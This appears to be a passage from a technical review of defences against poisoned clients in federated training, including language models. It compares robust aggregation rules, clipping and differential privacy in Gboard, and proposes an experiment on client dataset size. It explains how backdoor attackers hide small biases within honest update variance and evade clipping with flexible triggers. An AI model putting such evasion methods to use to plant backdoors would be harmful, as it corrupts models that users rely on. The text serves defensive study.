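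Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of about 256,000 for a model trained with plain averaging. This exceeds the vocabulary size of all three models, so the model did worse than a uniform guess. Either the measurement was wrong or training had ruined the model, and if training had ruined it, the attack rates are hard to interpret.

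Whether two to five bad clients out of ten is realistic depends on who can join the federation. Chen and colleagues expect federations that fine-tune large models to have a few dozen to a few hundred institutions as members. For 20% of them to be bad, many organisations would have to collude or an attacker would have to break into many of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely for banks and hospitals, which have contracts and professional IT staff. In a project that anyone can join, however, one person could pose as several members.

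### Changing the amount of data per client

Every client in these language experiments was short of data by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' standard, which compares the number of examples per client with the number of trained parameters. Because no client had enough data to serve as a comparison, the experiments can't show what effect the shortage had.

| Experiment | Examples per client | Trained parameters per example | What the researchers varied |
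|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 247 on average | 40,000 | Bad share, trigger, timing, size of the update, defences |
| Tao and colleagues | 500 | 6,800 (Llama) | Bad share, model, source of the data, defences |
| Chen and colleagues | At most 1,000 | At least 17,000 | Number of bad clients, share of poisoned examples, differences between clients, defences |

None of the three studies varied the number of examples per honest client while keeping everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues came closest, with two experiments that changed the clients' data in other ways.

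In the first, increasing the poisoned share of each bad client's data from 20% to 80% raised the attack's average success rate under plain averaging from 28% to 75%. (The 28% is the average of the paper's individual results, though its text gives that average as 38%.) This shows that attackers gain from having more poisoned examples, but not whether they gain when honest clients have fewer clean ones.

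In the second experiment, they sorted the training text into five groups by length and divided these among the clients with varying degrees of unevenness. The attacks' average success rate was 56% with the most uneven split, 73% with a nearly even one and 66% with a random one, which contradicts their claim that differences between clients made the attacks more effective. Much of the gap between the most uneven and nearly even splits comes from one trigger, which succeeded for only 6% of prompts in the former and 56% in the latter. An uneven split can also give some clients more examples than others, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of content from those of dataset size. Text length is also a poor proxy for topic or dialect.

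The closest experiment to a direct test uses images. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided one set of photographs among 1,000 clients with 50 each, and then among 5,000 clients with 10 each. In both cases, 1% of clients were malicious. Because the total amount of data and the malicious share stay fixed, Yin and colleagues' formula predicts that attackers can do more damage when each client has less data.

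They observed "no clear effect" across their datasets and defences. Two of their attacks became more harmful on photographs with norm clipping as clients' datasets shrank, as the formula would suggest, but nothing changed on handwriting with robust rules. They nevertheless recommend a minimum dataset size for clients to improve robustness, which fits the result on photographs better than the overall finding.

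An effect of the predicted size would have been hard to see. Cutting each dataset to a fifth of its size multiplies the attack term $\alpha/\sqrt n$ by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. With clipping and 1% of clients malicious, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and the change from doubling that loss could easily be smaller than the random variation between runs.

Several other things may have changed along with the size of the datasets:

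- If the number of clients per round stayed the same, a round contained only a fifth as many photographs after the second division. The honest average became noisier, whatever the attackers did.
- Clients made a fixed number of passes over their data, so those with 10 photographs took fewer training steps than those with 50. Fewer steps usually mean a shorter update.
- Each attacker who used false data had 100 times as many examples as the average honest client. That came to 5,000 in the first division and 1,000 in the second. The total was the same, since there were five times as many attackers, but each bad update drew on less poison.
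- A random handful of 10 photographs will miss three or four of the ten kinds of object in the collection, while 50 will usually include them all. This is ordinary sampling noise. But if an experiment also deals out the labels unevenly on purpose, the effect of small datasets gets mixed up with the effect of uneven labels.

### A test that would isolate it

A test on text could avoid most of these problems. It could use 10,000 Reddit users with 240 sentences each, which is close to the average in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment. In the first version, each user would be one client. In the second, the researchers would divide each user's sentences at random among 4 clients, and in the third among 24. The corpus and the differences between its writers would stay the same, and only the amount of text per client would change. The division has to be random because consecutive sentences often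 share a topic, so splitting them in order would tend to give a user's clients text on different topics.

The researchers would then run every version twice, once with 1% of clients bad and once with exactly 100 bad clients. The table shows how the attack term should change relative to the first version. "Light tails" refers to Yin and colleagues' rate, $\alpha/\sqrt n$, and "heavy tails" to Zhu and colleagues' rate, $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$.

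| Clients | Sentences each | 1% bad, either rate | 100 bad clients, light tails | 100 bad clients, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 240 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 60 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 240,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

These rates describe the worst case for the best possible method, so a real defence should be expected to match their direction but not the exact numbers. If El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right about small client datasets, attacks should do more harm from row to row when the share of bad clients is fixed. The runs with 100 bad clients could also show which kind of tail language data have. If dividing the text weakened those attackers, it would suggest light tails, and if it made no difference, heavy ones.

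For a fair comparison, the server should pick 1% of clients in every round, which is 100, 400 or 2,400 clients depending on the version. Each round then contains about 24,000 sentences in every version. Each client should compute one gradient on all its text, so that all clients take the same number of steps. With no bad clients and plain averaging, the three versions should then produce almost the same model, so the researchers can check their set-up by comparing the results. Federated averaging with several local steps could be tested in a separate experiment.

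Gradients computed on 10 sentences will be noisier, and usually longer, than gradients computed on 240, so a clipping limit chosen for the first version would shorten far more honest updates in the third. Setting the limit at the same percentile of honest updates' lengths in each version would avoid this.

The total amount of poisoned data can also differ between versions. If each bad client has as many sentences as an honest one, 1% of clients hold 24,000 poisoned sentences in every version. But 100 bad clients would hold 24,000 in the first version and only 1,000 in the third, and their attack might weaken for that reason alone. The runs with a fixed number of attackers should therefore include some attackers who keep 240 sentences each in every version.

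Dividing the text also changes coverage. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 users mention a certain bakery, once each. After the 24-way division, 50 clients still mention it, but out of 240,000. If 1% of clients are bad, the attackers outnumber these clients by 2 to 1 in the first version and by 48 to 1 in the third. An attack on the bakery's name could therefore become more effective because of sparse coverage, even if sampling noise played no part. Using a trigger that no honest user types would remove this problem. A separate experiment could then test coverage by keeping 240 sentences per client and changing only the number of users who mention the bakery.

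None of this would take much computing time. On Bagdasaryan and colleagues' server, one pass over a client's posts took about 0.1 seconds, so a round of 100 clients would take about 10 seconds and 1,000 rounds about three hours. The versions with more clients would take somewhat longer because they have more updates to handle. There would still be time to repeat each run several times, which Chen and colleagues' erratic results suggest would be necessary.

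A similar test could divide the 5,000 examples in Tao and colleagues' set-up among 10, 50 or 250 clients. Starting from two bad clients out of ten, it could either keep the bad share at 20%, which gives 10 and then 50 bad clients, or keep the number at two. The server would have to pick the same share of clients in each version, and every client would have to make the same number of passes over its data. If every client instead took ten training steps, one with 20 examples would repeat them many times, while one with 500 might not get through its data once.

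## Aggregation rules that discount outlying updates

Many defences change only the formula the server uses to combine updates. They replace the mean with an aggregate that a few extreme updates can't shift very far. The server can judge an update only by comparing it with the others, so these defences should work least well when small datasets make honest updates vary widely.

### The rules on a small example

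In an example with a two-parameter model and five clients, four honest clients send the updates (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), whose mean is (2.25, 2). A bad client sends (9, 9).

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 9, so its median is 2. The median for the second parameter is also 2.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values and averages the rest. With $b$ = 1, it averages 2, 2 and 4 for the first parameter and 2, 2 and 3 for the second.

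*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $m-b-2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest total. In this example, each total covers two neighbours. The server keeps (1, 2), which has a total of 4, while the other honest updates have 6, 6 and 10 and the bad one has 159. Krum leaves the farthest updates out of each total because two bad clients could otherwise cooperate, with one dragging the centre away and the other submitting an update at the new centre.

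The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. It has no simple formula, so the server approximates it by repeatedly averaging the updates, each time giving less weight to those far from the current estimate.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3.6, 3.4) | 1.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.67, 2.33) | 0.53 |
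| Krum | (1, 2) | 1.25 |
| Geometric median | (2.33, 2.45) | 0.46 |

If the bad client sent (900, 900), the mean would jump to (181.8, 181.6) and the other results would hardly move.

Krum's error in this example is one honest client's own deviation. That is a serious drawback when datasets are small, because noisy updates need averaging to be usable. In the running example of 500 phones with 400 sentences each, an honest phone's update lies about 59σ from the right answer, while the mean of all the updates lies about 2.6σ from it. Even when Krum picks an honest phone, the server gets an update that is about 59σ off.

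*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) puts a number on this for a slight variant of Krum. The squared distance between its output and the honest mean is at most

$$6\left(1+\frac{b}{m-2b}\right)$$

times the honest updates' average squared distance from that mean. This factor never falls below 6, however few clients are bad. For the best possible rule it is about $b/(m-2b)$, or 0.01 with 5 bad phones among 500.

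### What the rules assume about honest updates

Skewed data bias the geometric median and Krum as well as the median, because all three estimate the middle of the updates. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a power law with density $3/x^4$ for values above 1. Its mean is 1.5, its median is about 1.26, and its mean after trimming 1% from each end is 1.45.

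Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this can spoil training even when nobody attacks. On some simple convex problems with bounded variance, these three rules fail to reach the optimum that plain averaging reaches. They also trained models on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before and 16 clients each computing gradients on a single image. None of the three rules could exceed 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean was not limited in this way. They advise caution with the median and Krum when batches are small or data are heavy-tailed, and they name language tasks as a typical case. Training a phone keyboard's model involves both small batches and heavy-tailed data.

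The trimmed mean avoids the median's extra error of order $1/n$, which is an advantage when datasets are small. But Yin and colleagues' guarantee for it requires light tails and a server that knows an upper bound on the share of bad clients. Wang and colleagues (2026) concede that this share is usually unknown, so nobody can fix the amount of trimming in advance. Trimming too much also has a drawback, since cutting 4% from each end of the power law above lowers the result from 1.45 to 1.40.

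Krum's guarantee depends on the length of the true gradient, $\|\mu\|$. Blanchard and colleagues require

$$\eta\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac dn} < \|\mu\| ,$$

where $\eta$ grows with the number of clients and the number of bad ones. For 5 bad phones among 500, $\eta$ is about 32, so the true gradient would have to be longer than 1,900σ. The noise in a single example's gradient is only about 1,200σ long. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as training approaches an optimum, so the condition must fail at some point. It fails earlier when clients have less data.

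### A bias smaller than the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do harm by sending small changes, which a rule that discards outliers will miss because they aren't outliers. Early work on these rules had assumed that the changes must be large to do harm.

In the running example, honest phones' values for a single parameter spread by about 0.05σ. About a third of them lie farther than that from the centre, so no sensible rule would treat a value 0.05σ off as suspicious. Over 1.4 million parameters, deviations of that size put an update 59σ from the centre, but that is also the ordinary distance for an honest phone. A consistent bias accumulates over many rounds, whereas honest deviations mostly cancel out.

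Baruch and colleagues tested whether attackers could hide harmful updates within the ordinary variation between clients' updates to image classifiers. With 20% of clients corrupt, the attack cut accuracy on one dataset by 50%, and in other runs it planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. Krum and the trimmed mean were among the rules that failed to stop it. All clients' training data came from the same source, so sampling noise alone produced enough variation to hide the attack.

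This is the clearest way that small datasets increase vulnerability. All four rules judge updates only relative to one another, so multiplying every update by ten makes the result ten times as large. None sets a fixed limit on how far an update can be from the rest, so a larger bias can look ordinary when honest updates are more spread out.

Krum can select a bad update near the centre over honest ones, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment. Honest phones' updates are about 84σ from each other but only 59σ from the centre. A bad update with less noise than an honest one can therefore have a bias of nearly 59σ and still be closer to its neighbours than any honest update is.

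### Filtering by direction

The rules so far look at one parameter at a time or at total distance, and a coordinated bias can pass both checks. Spectral filtering looks for directions in which the updates vary more than honest noise should allow:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the updates, and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a cutoff, return the mean and stop.
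3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the updates that lie farthest out along that direction, and start again.

In the small example, the updates vary most along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 15.8. The bad update accounts for 77% of that variance. After the filter removes that update, the largest remaining variance is 1.2. This is below the cutoff of 2, so the filter stops and returns (2.25, 2), the mean of the honest updates.

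For well-behaved noise this removes the factor of $\sqrt d$ from the attack error. An honest phone's 59σ is spread over 1.4 million directions, with a variance of only $\sigma^2/n$ in each. Bad clients who want to move the mean have to lean the same way. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients lean by $t$, they add about $\alpha t^2$ to the variance in that direction. To stay hidden they need

$$\alpha t^2 \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad\text{so they move the mean by at most about}\qquad \alpha t \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}} .$$

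The number of parameters has dropped out.

That calculation assumes the server knows the true variance in every direction. In practice, the server has to estimate the variance from 500 updates, which can't cover 1.4 million directions. In the direction of any single honest update, the measured variance is about $(59\sigma)^2/500$, or 7σ², nearly 3,000 times the true value. Five bad phones leaning by 59σ would add 35σ² and still stand out, but five leaning by a few σ might not.

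Zhu and colleagues give error rates for several rules. The table shows the values of their formulas for the phone example, omitting constants and a further logarithm that appears in all of the upper bounds.

| Rule | Attack term | Sampling term | Share of bad clients it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | $\sqrt{\alpha d/n}$ = 5.9σ | $d/\sqrt{nm}$ = 3,100σ | Up to 1/2 |
| Filter, first cutoff | $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$ = 0.005σ | $d/\sqrt{nm}$ = 3,100σ | Up to 1/2 |
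| Filter, second cutoff | $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$ = 0.005σ | $\sqrt{d\log d/(nm)}$ = 10σ | Not established |
| Filter after averaging in groups | $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$ = 0.005σ | $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$ = 2.6σ | Not established |
| Best possible | $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$ = 0.005σ | $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$ = 2.6σ | Up to 1/2 |

The 3,100σ figure is so large more because of the proof than because of the rules. With normal noise, the median's sampling error would be about 3.3σ. Even in the best case, though, the sampling term is hundreds of times the attack term, because the phones together have so little data relative to the number of parameters.

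The filter's cutoff has the same problem, because the proof requires it to grow with $d\log d/(\alpha m)$. With 500 phones, the first cutoff is more than 20,000σ², which would let through the attack that adds 35σ². A lower cutoff would probably catch that attack, but the theorem would no longer apply. A lower cutoff would also catch more honest clients who share a dialect, because their updates deviate in the same direction.

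Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on two sets of small images, divided at random among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The filter and a related method kept good accuracy under every attack tested, while each of the other rules failed under at least one. The researchers set the variance limit by hand and didn't vary the amount of data per client.

### The cost at language-model size

Filtering whole updates would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues cut each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtered every block separately. The table gives the approximate number of operations for one round with 500 updates and 1% of clients bad, again without constants and logarithms.

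| Rule | Operations | 1.4 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | $md$ | $7\times10^{8}$ | $4\times10^{12}$ |
| Krum | $m^2d$ | $3.5\times10^{11}$ | $2\times10^{15}$ |
| Filter on whole updates | $\alpha m^2d^3$ | $7\times10^{21}$ | $1.3\times10^{33}$ |
| Filter in blocks of 1,000 | $10^6\,\alpha m^2 d$ | $3.5\times10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{19}$ |

At $10^{15}$ operations a second, filtering whole updates would take about 80 days per round for the early Gboard model and would be infeasible for an 8-billion-parameter model. Filtering in blocks would take a few seconds for the Gboard model and five or six hours for the larger one.

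Splitting the parameters into blocks brings back part of the penalty for dimension, because an attacker can hide a little bias in each block. With $K$ blocks, the attack error can grow by a factor of $\sqrt K$. For 1.4 million parameters that factor is 37, which raises the error from 0.005σ to 0.19σ. This is still far below the 5.9σ for rules that treat every parameter separately.

Zhu and colleagues cite faster algorithms that would make filtering whole updates about as fast as taking the median, though they didn't test them. Memory is a harder problem. A server that takes a mean can add each update to a running total and delete it, but one that compares updates has to keep them all. At two bytes per number, 500 updates to an 8-billion-parameter model take up 8 terabytes. Fine-tuning with LoRA makes this manageable. With the 3.4 million trained parameters in Tao and colleagues' Llama experiment,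 500 updates would fit in 3.4 gigabytes.

### Averaging over time

If honest scatter gives attackers room, the server can try to reduce the scatter before it applies a rule. With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$v_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,v_i .$$

An exponential moving average with $\beta$ = 0.9 averages over roughly the last ten gradients. If their errors are independent, the variance falls to about a nineteenth of a single gradient's. A bias that points the same way every round doesn't shrink, so it becomes easier to detect.

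Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some kind of memory is necessary. They consider any method whose result doesn't depend on which client sent which update, a class that includes all the rules above when applied to plain gradients. For strongly convex losses, the excess loss of such a method can stay at the order of

$$\frac{\alpha V}{c} ,$$

where $V$ is the total variance of one client's gradient and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves, no matter how long training lasts. With client momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient falls towards zero instead. In their tests on photographs, with 25 clients that took part in every round, momentum generally improved all the rules.

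Momentum helps a client with ten examples less than the proof implies, because the proof assumes that each gradient comes from fresh, independent data. If the client draws one of its ten examples at random each round, nine tenths of the variance comes from which example it drew, and momentum averages that part away. The remaining tenth comes from which ten examples the client has, and averaging over rounds cannot reduce it. With $\beta$ = 0.9, the variance falls to 15% of its original value, compared with 5% for fresh data, and it can never fall below 10%. If the client uses all ten examples every round, momentum removes none of its sampling noise.

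A clinic that trains on the same 20 records in every round sends updates that deviate consistently from those of other clients. Momentum makes this deviation easier to detect, but it does the same for an attacker's bias, so the server still can't tell the clinic from an attacker.

A phone will probably take part only once, so it has no earlier gradients to average. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, call reliance on past gradients impractical for this reason, and leave open whether anything else can close the gap. Gboard's early training used momentum on the server, which carried forward earlier totals without tracking which client had sent what, so the lower bound still applies. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the bound applies to every algorithm if different clients can be bad in each round.

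What a phone can do is take several training steps within its one round. Allouah and colleagues show that with $K$ local steps, and step sizes small enough to keep the local models from drifting apart, the lasting squared error from bad clients is of order

$$\frac{\hat b}{m}\left(\frac{V_1}{K}+\zeta^2\right),$$

where $V_1$ is the total variance of a single example's gradient, $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity and $\hat b$ is the number of bad clients that the rule has to tolerate in a round. Increasing $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks in their experiments on handwritten characters and photographs. But this proof, too, assumes a new example at every step. A phone with 400 sentences gets no further reduction in sampling noise after 400 steps, and one with ten sentences gets none after ten.

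### Averaging across clients

The server can also average over clients instead of over time. Sampling noise is independent across clients even if each client's dataset never changes, so this works for phones that appear once and for hospitals with fixed records. The drawback is that averaging mixes bad updates with good ones.

In bucketing, the simplest version, the server divides the updates at random into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed it in their paper on heterogeneous data. It corrects the median in their example, where clients are split almost evenly between −1 and +1. After averaging in random pairs, roughly a quarter of the pairs give −1, half give 0 and a quarter give +1, so the median is 0 instead of −1.

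Averaging updates in groups of $s$ cuts the variance by a factor of $s$, but one bad client can corrupt a whole group, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor. With groups of ten, 500 phones become 50 averages, each about as precise as an update from a phone with 4,000 sentences. Five bad phones can corrupt up to five of these averages, raising the bad share from 1% to as much as 10%.

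Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the tails of the distribution. Bucketing in groups of $s$ replaces $\alpha$ by $s\alpha$ and $n$ by $sn$. This multiplies Yin and colleagues' attack term, $\alpha/\sqrt n$, by $\sqrt s$, or about 3.2 for groups of ten, and leaves Zhu and colleagues' term, $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, unchanged. The median's error from skewed data, which is of order $1/n$, becomes ten times smaller with groups of ten. So bucketing mainly reduces the harm that robust rules do to honest clients, and it gives no extra protection against attackers under either rate.

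Groups can't be too large, because those containing a bad client must remain a minority. Zhu and colleagues' theory requires slightly more than $2\alpha m$ groups, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of bad clients and $m$ is the number of clients. For 500 phones with 1% bad and a 1% chance of failure, that means 14 groups of about 35, of which five could contain a bad phone. In their experiments, the versions with groups did somewhat worse than filtering alone, despite having the better theoretical rate. Malkani notes that small consortia often have too few members to form groups. Four hospitals can't form them safely, and six can form only three pairs, which tolerate one bad hospital.

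Bucketing doesn't help with rare words either. In the bakery example, 100 of 100,000 clients were bad and 50 honest ones mentioned the bakery. Groups would need fewer than 500 clients each to guarantee that most contain no bad client. Even at 500 clients per group, only about 22% of groups would include one of the 50, so the median over groups would still leave out the bakery's name.

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which chooses the groups by distance. The server replaces each update with the average of the $m-b$ updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. In the small example, the four nearest to each honest update are the four honest ones, so each honest update becomes their mean, (2.25, 2). The bad update becomes about (4, 4). Krum would then return the honest mean instead of (1, 2).

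Mixing would replace each of the 500 phones' updates with an average of 495 updates, reducing its noise from 59σ to about 2.7σ. This fixes Krum's worst fault, which is that it keeps a single client's noise. Mixing doesn't remove the dependence on $\sqrt d$, because it still selects neighbours by total distance. Honest phones' updates are 84σ apart, so a bad update anywhere within that distance will probably end up in the averages. Mixing also doesn't save computing time, because the server still has to compare every pair of updates.

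### How many clients to sample

Every rule here fails when bad clients outnumber honest ones in a round, and in a small random sample they sometimes will. Allouah and colleagues work out how many clients the server has to pick. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole network is bad, training lasts $T$ rounds, and the server wants bad clients to stay in the minority in every round with probability at least $p$. It is enough to pick

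$$m \ge \left\lceil\frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{D\!\left(\frac12,\alpha\right)}\right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(x,y) = x\ln\frac xy + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y} .$$

For $\alpha$ = 1%, 3,000 rounds and $p$ = 99%, this gives 11 clients. A server that picks far fewer will probably have at least one round with a bad majority.

Eleven clients are enough to avoid that outcome, but not for a small error. With so few, the server has to prepare for rounds in which nearly half the clients are bad, so it uses a rule that discards nearly everything except the middle. Larger samples stay closer to the true share. According to Allouah and colleagues, the error from bad clients reaches its best possible order once

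$$m \ge \left\lceil\max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-\alpha)^2},\ \frac3\alpha\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}\right\rceil + 2 ,$$

which is about 4,200 in the same example. Beyond that point, picking more clients still reduces the ordinary sampling error but not the order of the damage that bad ones can do.

Gboard's largest early rounds, with 500 phones, fall between the two thresholds. Under a related condition in the same paper, the server should prepare for 20 bad phones in a round of this size, although the average is only five. A trimmed mean would then have to drop the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for every parameter, or 8% of the values. Because each phone has little data, most of the dropped values would be noise from honest phones.

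Allouah and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them bad. They combined neighbour mixing with a trimmed mean, and training failed when the server picked fewer than 30 clients per round. The first formula can also be applied to Tao and colleagues' language-model experiments, in which three of ten clients were bad and training lasted 100 rounds. For 99% confidence, it requires 124 clients. With only ten available, the server would have had to use all of them in every round, but it used three.

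### A few clients with unequal datasets

Even when every client takes part, a small consortium may have too few members for some rules. To tolerate one bad client, Krum needs at least five participants, and Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs at least seven. Malkani found that with four hospitals and one assumed attacker, the trimmed mean was identical to the median, and no robust rule is valid if two of the four may be bad.

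When clients hold different amounts of data, a robust rule can weight them equally or by dataset size. Most weight them equally, so a hospital with 30 patients has as much influence as one with 199. If clients are weighted by dataset size, as in federated averaging, an attacker needs a majority of the data instead of a majority of the clients. In Malkani's skin-image data, the largest centre holds more than half of the training images, so it alone determines the result of a weighted median or geometric median.

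Malkani had each hospital attack in turn and compared the result with training without that hospital. Losing the honest data of the largest skin-image centre lowered balanced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points. When that centre attacked, balanced accuracy fell by a further 2.3 to 3.8 points under the rules that counted centres equally, and by a further 16.1 to 25.1 points under the rules that relied on weights.

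## Limits on the influence of any one client

When client datasets are small, honest updates vary so much that the server can hardly tell which updates are suspicious. Some defences avoid that judgement by limiting how far any one client, honest or bad, can move the model.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens every update longer than a limit $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_i) = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right) .$$

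The server then takes a plain mean. Each of the $m$ clients contributes at most $C/m$, so $b$ bad clients can move the mean by at most

$$\frac{bC}{m}$$

from where it would be if they had sent zeros. (Compared with the honest updates they could have sent, the difference can be twice as large.) Take the five clients whose updates average 1.0, one of which sends 101 instead of 1.0. Without clipping, the mean rises to 21. With $C$ = 1.5, it rises to 1.1. The bound doesn't require an honest majority, and the server doesn't have to compare updates with each other.

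Choosing $C$ is difficult. In the running example, 5 of 500 phones are bad and each phone holds 400 sentences, so sampling noise makes a typical honest update about 59σ long. Suppose the true gradient, which all honest updates share, is σ long. A limit of 60σ leaves most honest updates unchanged. The honest phones then move the mean by 0.99σ in the right direction, and the bad phones can move it by up to 0.6σ in any direction.

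With a limit of 6σ, the bad phones can move the mean by only 0.06σ. But the server also cuts each honest update, including the part that all honest phones share, to about a tenth of its length, so the honest phones move the mean by only 0.1σ. Training becomes ten times slower, and the bad phones have as much influence relative to the honest ones as before. If the server takes larger steps to make up for the slowdown, it enlarges the attack too.

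Once the limit is tight enough to shorten nearly every honest update, the attackers' push divided by the honest push is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt{d/n}}{\|\mu\|} ,$$

which doesn't contain $C$ at all. It does contain $n$. With 4 sentences per phone the ratio is about 6, and the bad phones can reverse the direction of training. With 40,000 it is about 0.06. So under clipping, small client datasets do help a fixed share of bad clients. The ratio also rises during training, because $\mu$ shrinks as the model improves. In the example with 400 sentences, the bad phones could stall training once the true gradient fell to about 0.6σ.

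Clipping treats unusual honest clients better than a median does, because it shortens a long update from someone who writes in a dialect but still counts it. In the bakery example, where 50 honest clients and 100 bad ones mention a village bakery, the median over all clients left out the bakery's name. With a clipped mean, the model would still learn something about the bakery, but probably the attackers' version. A bad client can use its whole allowance $C$ on the bakery, while an honest client's update covers everything else its owner wrote. If the bakery accounts for 1% of the length of an honest update, the 50 honest clients together contribute 0.5$C$, and a single bad client can outweigh them.

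### Tests of clipping

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images each. The server picked 30 clients per round, one of them malicious, and the attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. A limit of 5 didn't stop it on its own, but adding a little random noise to each parameter helped.

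By the formula above, the limit that worked let the attacker move the mean by 0.1 per round, and the one that failed allowed 0.17. That margin is narrow, and the lower limit was practical only because honest updates were so short. Sun and colleagues didn't vary the number of images per client, so their results don't show how the margin changes when honest updates get noisier.

Later results on text are less encouraging. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on photographs from 90% to 26%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and on tweets one worked 43% of the time. Adding noise lowered two of the Reddit figures to 57% and 55%. The clipping limits differed between datasets, so the comparison between photographs and text is rough.

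Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model to $bC/m$, but a short move in a well-chosen direction may be enough. *FTA* (2023) presents an attack with flexible triggers that needs a much smaller change to the model than earlier attacks did. On three image datasets, clipping largely stopped the earlier attacks but had less effect on the flexible-trigger attack, which eventually reached a success rate above 98% on handwritten characters.

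In the same experiments, the lengths of honest updates fluctuated too much early in training for a fixed limit to work. The server therefore set a new limit each round, equal to the average length after leaving out the longest and shortest updates. This limit rises with sampling noise, so when clients have little data, it also lets longer bad updates through.

### User-level differential privacy

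Differential privacy adds random noise to clipping. Its purpose is to stop anyone from learning about a person's data by studying the model, but a model that barely depends on one person's data is also hard for one person to corrupt. In each round, the server

1. clips every update to length $C$,
2. adds up the clipped updates,
3. adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $zC$ to each parameter of the total, and
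4. divides by the number of clients.

The number $z$ is the noise multiplier. For user-level privacy, the guarantee compares training with and without one client's whole dataset. Whatever property the finished model might have, its probability may differ between the two cases by at most a factor $e^\varepsilon$, plus a tiny amount $\delta$:

$$P_{\text{with}} \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{\text{without}} + \delta .$$

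The guarantee is the same whether the client holds ten sentences or a million, because the limit $C$ is the same.

Let $P_b$ be the probability that the finished model contains a certain backdoor when $b$ bad clients take part. Adding the bad clients one at a time uses the inequality $b$ times, which gives

$$P_b \le e^{b\varepsilon} P_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{b\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} .$$

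The bound grows exponentially with $b$. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* accordingly describes differential privacy as both a strong and a weak defence against poisoned data. Differential privacy covers any goal an attacker might have, but only if there are few attackers, and the noise can make the model worse.

### The guarantees behind Gboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty keyboard models that Google trained and launched with differential privacy. By then, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for future launches. Each training round used 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7. A timer kept each phone from rejoining for two to six days, which capped its participation in training a next-word model at two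 to eight rounds.

For the British English model, Xu and colleagues settled on a limit of $C$ = 5. One phone could therefore move a round's average by at most 5/6,500, or 0.0008, in any direction. The noise in that direction had a standard deviation seven times as large. Across the model's 2.4 million or more parameters, the noise had a total length of at least 8, which is more than the server would accept from any single update. Training still works because the noise points in random directions and Google's method correlates it between rounds so that much of it cancels later.

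One experiment let the limit follow the median length of the updates. Each phone reports whether its update is shorter than the current limit, and the server adjusts the limit according to a noisy count of the answers. Bad clients have little influence on this limit. If 1% of clients always lied, it would settle near the 50.5th percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th. But with this method, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. A fixed limit worked at least as well.

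Despite the added noise, the private next-word models for American English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese performed about as well as the non-private neural networks they replaced, with differences of 0.4% or less. But the privacy guarantee was much weaker for languages with few users, because each phone had to take part in training more often. Brazilian Portuguese had an estimated 16.6 million phones, while European Portuguese had 0.83 million.

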